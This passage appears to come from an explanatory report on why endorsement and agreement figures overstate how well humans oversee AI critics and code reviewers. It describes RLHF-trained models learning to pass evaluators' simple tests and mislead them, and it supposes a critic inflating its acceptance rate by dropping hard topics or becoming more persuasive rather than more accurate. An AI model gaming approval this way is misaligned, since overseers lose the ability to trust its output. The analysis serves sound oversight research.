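*FindTheFlaws* set a harder task, requiring programmers who judged a program wrong to supply an input that made it fail. For the mountain program, this means knowing that the flaw matters only when two of the three greatest heights are equal.

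An evaluator who can run the program can find its output, or an input that makes it fail, by trial and error. Even without running it, a careful person can follow the code line by line and work out what it outputs without seeing why that output is a problem. Also asking what the program should output guards against this, but only if the evaluator has to work that out from the instructions.

The best test of whether someone can recognise the flaw in a new case includes code that has the same flaw in a different form, as well as similar-looking code that is harmless. The expression `sorted(set(heights), reverse=True)[:3]` contains no check for equal heights, but `set` removes duplicates, so the program still leaves out a mountain that ties with another. A program meant to list every different height once, however, can loop through all the sorted heights with the original check and be correct.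 Someone who has learned only that "checking for equal heights is a bug" will get both cases wrong.

Suppose an evaluator has to classify four new cases as faulty or safe. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. In the earlier group of 100 evaluators, 40 understood the flaw. If 36 of them pass this test and the other 60 evaluators guess, about four of the 60 will also pass. Someone who passes then has about a 0.91 probability of understanding the flaw, compared with 0.44 for someone who merely agreed with the critique. If a quarter of the 60 know a rule of thumb that happens to fit all four cases and the rest guess, the probability for someone who passes falls to 0.67.

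If the cases are too similar to the original, evaluators can pass from memory, but if the cases are too different, evaluators may fail for an unrelated reason, such as not knowing what `set` does. Evaluators may also learn about the flaw from the questions, so a pass does not prove that they understood it when they read the critique.

A person who passes a test of understanding may still not apply that understanding at work. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested could identify an impossible statistic when asked to review it, but gave it weight when considering several sources. Evaluators may likewise look harder for a flaw when they know they are being tested. A company can allow for this by mixing new test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without identifying them.

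## How figures built on agreement overstate human review

Almost any review system produces agreement figures as a by-product, whereas planting flaws, writing sham critiques and testing evaluators on new cases all take work. An agreement figure is therefore often the easiest answer when somebody asks how well people are checking an AI system's output, but it can make human review look much better than it is.

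### Crediting people with the critic's accuracy

Suppose a company reports that its reviewers reach the right verdict on 93% of an AI critic's comments. If the critic is right 92% of the time, the reviewers added only one percentage point over the critic alone. The company should report this gain alongside the 93%.

With *p*, *H* and *F* as before (the share of critiques that are correct, and the rates at which reviewers endorse correct and wrong ones),

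gain = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) − *p*(1 − *H*)

Reviewers gain by rejecting wrong critiques and lose by rejecting correct ones. In this example, they might endorse 98% of the correct critiques and 64% of the wrong ones. They would then gain 2.9 points and lose 1.8.

An update now makes the critic right 97% of the time, and the reviewers work exactly as they did before. Their accuracy rises to 96.1%, which the company could present as an improvement in human review. But they now score 0.9 points below the critic alone, whereas before the update they scored a point above it.

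Figures on how much code gets reviewed can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic reported that 16% of its code changes received substantive review comments before it introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% afterwards. Much of that increase presumably comes from the AI's own comments, so it doesn't show that people examined more of the code. The company also described a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system. The AI provided a real benefit by flagging the change, which the engineer later said they would not have caught alone.

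Reviewers can be useful even if they don't improve average accuracy. They may catch the rare flaw that would have done the most harm, and an organisation may want somebody to take responsibility for each decision. A company that keeps reviewers to catch such flaws could report which serious ones they caught that the critic missed or misjudged, since overall accuracy would not show this.

### Several reviewers, one critique

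Requiring three reviewers to approve a critique, instead of one, gives more protection against wrong critiques when the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer endorses wrong critiques 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all three endorse a wrong critique about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If they all rely on the same cue, such as the critic's confident tone, they reach the same verdict, and the rate stays at 70%.

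| | All three endorse a wrong critique | At least two endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 34% | 78% |
| Reviewers who follow the same cue | 70% | 70% |

The last column shows that independence does not help if the company decides by majority vote. When each reviewer is more likely than not to endorse a wrong critique, a majority is even more likely to. Requiring all three to agree does help when the reviewers are independent, but it also rejects some correct critiques. If each reviewer endorses 95% of the correct ones, all three will endorse only 86% of them.

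Unanimous approval should raise confidence more when reviewers judge independently than when they all follow the same cue. If a critic is right 80% of the time, a critique endorsed by three independent reviewers has a 91% chance of being correct. If all three followed the same cue, the chance is 84%, the same as after one endorsement.

A small experiment illustrates how a shared critique might bring reviewers' ratings closer together. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, took a paper that the AI conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. The researchers had ChatGPT write a critique of the paper without a rating, and gave the critique to four other people, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. These four could look at the paper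 itself, but only two did.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have drawn all four ratings towards the middle. Someone who saw only the new ratings might think that independent reviewers had strongly agreed.

But this result comes from one paper and four people, so it can only illustrate the problem. The original reviewers were different people, and their ratings date from after the authors' reply. The researchers also chose the paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much. Four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a shared critique, just as a student picked for an unusually bad exam result will probably do better next time.

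The new reviewers do not seem to have simply adopted the AI's opinion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper based on its own critique, it gave an 8. A critique can apparently make people's judgements more alike without making them match the critic's.

A company can test whether reviewers make mistakes independently by showing the same sham critiques to three of them. If each endorses 70% of the shams and all three endorse about 34%, their mistakes are largely independent. If all three endorse a much higher share, the same shams tend to fool them all. The reviewers might be relying on the same cue, or some shams might simply be harder to detect. For example, if half the shams fool each reviewer 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, three reviewers working independently will all endorse about 43% of them. In either case, three approvals offer less protection than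 the company might think.

Reviewers who record their own judgement before they see the critique, or before they see each other's verdicts, share fewer cues. Adding AI critics may help less. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms that different reviewers had made of the same scientific paper. The two criticisms were essentially the same in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Some of that overlap may come from AI systems noticing the same real problems. But a complaint repeated by a second AI critic is weaker support than one repeated by a reviewer with different habits.

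### Asking people whether a review was useful

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, ran the largest trial of its kind, in which an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and appeared beside reviews by at least two people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of authors and committee members, which received 5,834 responses about AI and human reviews.

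Of the responses about AI reviews, 53.9% agreed that the reviews were useful and 20.2% disagreed. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest difference in identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues.

The survey was voluntary, so people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part. Committee members returned 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews. The committee had more than 28,000 members, so at most about 5% of them answered.

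The survey measured opinions, and would have done so even if everyone had answered. Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching. An invented flaw can fit that description too, since other reviewers are unlikely to have raised it. Only 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. That figure does not measure the benefit either, because some of these members may have replaced a sound evaluation with a worse one, while some who kept a sound evaluation may have gained better reasons for it.

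To measure how well the AI found errors, Biswas and colleagues used an AI model to plant 783 errors in published papers, such as faults in the evaluation or the reasoning. The review system identified 64% of them, while a simpler system that wrote its review from a single prompt found 43%. These figures are useful for comparing critics, but they do not show what the conference's reviewers gained. To measure that, researchers could give the altered papers to two groups of reviewers, one with the AI reviews and one without, and compare both groups with the AI alone.

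Kim and colleagues asked experts more specific questions. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant the correct ones were, then whether those that were at least slightly significant had enough evidence. The human reviews came from the journals' reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
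|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Each paper's lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

In this table, the AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. A single question about usefulness would have hidden this pattern.

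The experts' comments also show that recognising a mistake could take close knowledge of the paper. One AI reviewer objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles. That tendency is real, so a well-informed reader might find the objection useful. The expert rejected it, citing the lines and the equation where the paper made the correction.

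Expert ratings also have limits. The experts can be wrong, and when two of them rated the significance of the same criticism, they chose the same level only 60% of the time. The AI reviewers also wrote in a fixed format, using quotations with a comment on each, which may have made their criticisms look better supported. The most important limit for human review is that the experts rated the critiques and not the people who would use them. A correct, significant and well-supported criticism can still persuade an author who does not understand it.

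Agreement with experts also does not show that an evaluator can do an expert's job. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the experts as judges of criticisms. On correctness, the best-performing model they describe agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the chance agreement of about 80% mentioned earlier implies that each expert called about 89% of the criticisms correct. A judge that called every criticism correct without reading any of them would therefore have agreed with the experts about 89% of the time. The AI judge may be much better than that, but the agreement figure alone does not show it.

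### What happens to the comments nobody answers

Companies that sell AI code reviewers publish many acceptance figures, which depend heavily on how the company counts comments that developers don't answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, counts a comment from its reviewer, Bugbot, as resolved if the developer has fixed the problem by the time the change is merged into the main code. Zhao compared six products this way in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, using an AI model to decide whether each comment had led to a fix.

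| AI code reviewer | Comments resolved |
|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78% |
| Greptile | 63% |
| CodeRabbit | 49% |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% |
| Codex | 45% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 31% |

Zhao wrote that Bugbot's rate had been 52% in July 2025, "indicating the rest were false positives". That does not follow, because developers also leave real problems unfixed. Cursor's *AI code review*, a guide for customers, reports that only about half of human reviewers' comments lead to a change straight away, and that good reviewers also leave notes for later. By Zhao's reasoning, about half of human comments would be false positives too.

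The opposite mistake is to count every comment as correct unless someone rejected it. The AI Corner, a website, did this when it called the share of findings that Anthropic's engineers had marked incorrect "the false positive rate".

Cursor's guide reports that about 52% of comments from another reviewer, Graphite, led to a code change, and that developers voted against fewer than 4%. Estimates of Graphite's error rate therefore range from under 4%, if only the comments with a negative vote were wrong, to about 48%, if every comment without a change was wrong.

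The software analytics company Jellyfish reported that 80.1% of its developers' reactions to Bugbot's comments were positive. But developers reacted to only 27.7% of the comments. About 22% of all comments therefore received a thumbs up and 6% a thumbs down, while 72% received no reaction.

On GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, "resolving" a comment closes the discussion, whatever the outcome. In August 2026, GitHub began letting developers record why they had closed a comment from its AI reviewer, by marking it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). A count of resolved comments that ignores these labels includes comments that developers judged incorrect along with those they addressed.

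Acceptance also depends on things other than whether a comment is right. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers resolved 36% to 43% of its AI reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They were less likely to resolve design comments straight away, because these often needed larger changes or more discussion. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) concluded from the company's own data that acceptance depended on the team and hardly at all on which AI model wrote the review, but one family of models had written most of the reviews. If teams matter that much, Zhao's table may partly reflect which teams use each product.

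The delivery company DoorDash built its own test for AI code reviewers to separate "was accepted" from "was real". When it examined disagreements between its human reviewers and an AI verifier, it found mistakes on both sides, so it combined several imperfect signals and treated none of them as the truth.

### Training a critic to win approval

An inflated agreement figure does more harm when a developer uses it to train the next system. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect for AI answers. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which, and had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

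The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on judgements of similar answers and once on people's general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
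| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, where approval rose least, people's overall error rate increased from 42.9% to 58.5%. They were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen a modest improvement.

The evaluators were as careful after the training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests. The programs were also harder to read, which made the evaluators rely on their tests even more.

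This happened even though no person had approved or rejected the programs during training. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to pass the kind of check that people make. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause.

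The models were small and are now old, and they wrote answers rather than critiques. Still, a developer who rewards a critic for endorsements creates the same incentive, because the endorsement rate goes up if the critic is right more often, but also if it gets better at persuading people when it is wrong.

Current products already use acceptance as a guide. Zhao described how Cursor tested each change to Bugbot and released it if the resolution rate rose. Bugbot now turns developers' reactions and replies into rules for later reviews. It also learns from problems that human reviewers raised and it missed, which gives it information that approval alone would not.

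None of this shows that Bugbot has learned to mislead anyone. A comment counts as resolved only if somebody changes the code, which takes more effort than a thumbs up, and a needless change may break a test. Cursor also reports that Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70% while the number of bugs it flagged per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so the rate did not rise merely because Bugbot flagged fewer bugs.

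A critic could also raise its acceptance rate by avoiding important subjects. Suppose developers resolve 40% of its 60 comments about small bugs and 20% of its 40 comments about design. Its overall rate is 32%. If it stops commenting on design, the rate rises to 40%, though its comments about bugs are no better and developers no longer hear about the design problems.

### What regulators expect of human review

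European regulators have warned against treating a person's approval as enough evidence of oversight. The EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by inventing a role for a human. Routinely applying an automatic result without real influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

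The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring decisions. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Most AI code reviewers probably fall outside these rules, but the same questions apply to them. A high agreement rate does not prove that a reviewer is a token presence, because a competent reviewer will usually agree with a good critic. An organisation needs other evidence to show the difference. Results on sham critiques can show that reviewers are competent to reject bad advice, and a record of rejections that the organisation acted on can show that they have the authority to reject it.

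### What agreement figures are good for

Agreement figures are useful because they are easy to collect in large numbers. A company whose developers judge 1,000 critiques a week can measure its endorsement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the rate falls from 80% to 70% after an update, the company will know within a week that something has changed. A test with 100 sham critiques takes much longer to prepare and has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

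A fall in the endorsement rate does not show what caused it, but it is a sign that the company should investigate, and developers' reasons for rejecting comments may suggest where to look. A team that endorses every comment is also worth investigating.

An endorsement rate can also help compare two versions of a critic, provided the company randomly assigns them to the same kinds of work. If evaluators treat both versions alike, *H* and *F* stay the same and the better critic gets the higher rate. But the difference may be small, because each extra percentage point of critic accuracy raises the rate by only *H* − *F* points. When *H* − *F* is 0.3, a critic that is right ten percentage points more often gains only three points of endorsement. If the new version is more persuasive, *F* will rise, and the rate may go up even if the critic is no more accurate.

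The agreement rate is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. A sudden change is worth investigating, but a steady or rising rate may hide a decline in evaluators' ability to tell correct critiques from wrong ones, as it did in the earlier example once evaluators could no longer spot the critic's wrong critiques by their length.

### What a sound report would contain

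A report on human review should give the endorsement rate along with the figures needed to interpret it. In this invented example, a company showed its reviewers 200 correct critiques of planted flaws and 200 sham critiques, with one reviewer judging each. It then had three reviewers judge each of 100 more shams. It used complaints that later testing had confirmed or refuted to estimate how often the critic is right.

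| What the company reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of critiques in ordinary work that reviewers judged at all | 70% |
| Endorsement rate for those critiques | 90% |
| Correct critiques endorsed in the test | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Shams endorsed in the test | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Shams that all three reviewers endorsed | 30 of 100 (about 9 if they were independent) |
| Accuracy of the critic alone | 90% |
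| Accuracy with human review | 91% |
| Gain from human review | 1 point, give or take 2.8 |
| Reviewers who endorsed a correct critique and then sorted new cases correctly | 95 of 190 (50%) |

The company could truthfully advertise a 90% endorsement rate and 91% accuracy. The other rows show that its reviewers endorse nearly half of the wrong critiques, often make the same mistakes as each other, and may add nothing to the critic's accuracy. Half of the correct endorsements came from people who could not recognise the flaw in a new case.

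The gain also depends on the estimate of how often the critic is right. With the same reviewers, the gain would be 7 points if the critic were right 80% of the time and −2 points if it were right 95% of the time. Relying on a single estimate is risky because the complaints that somebody has later tested may not be typical of the rest, so the company should report the gain for a range of estimates.

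The margin of 2.8 points covers only the chance variation in the test results, and most of it comes from the correct critiques, not the shams. When nine critiques in ten are correct, a small error in estimating how often reviewers reject them has a large effect on the gain. If the company tested 2,000 correct critiques instead of 200 and got the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 1.1 points, which would still be too wide to rule out a gain of zero.
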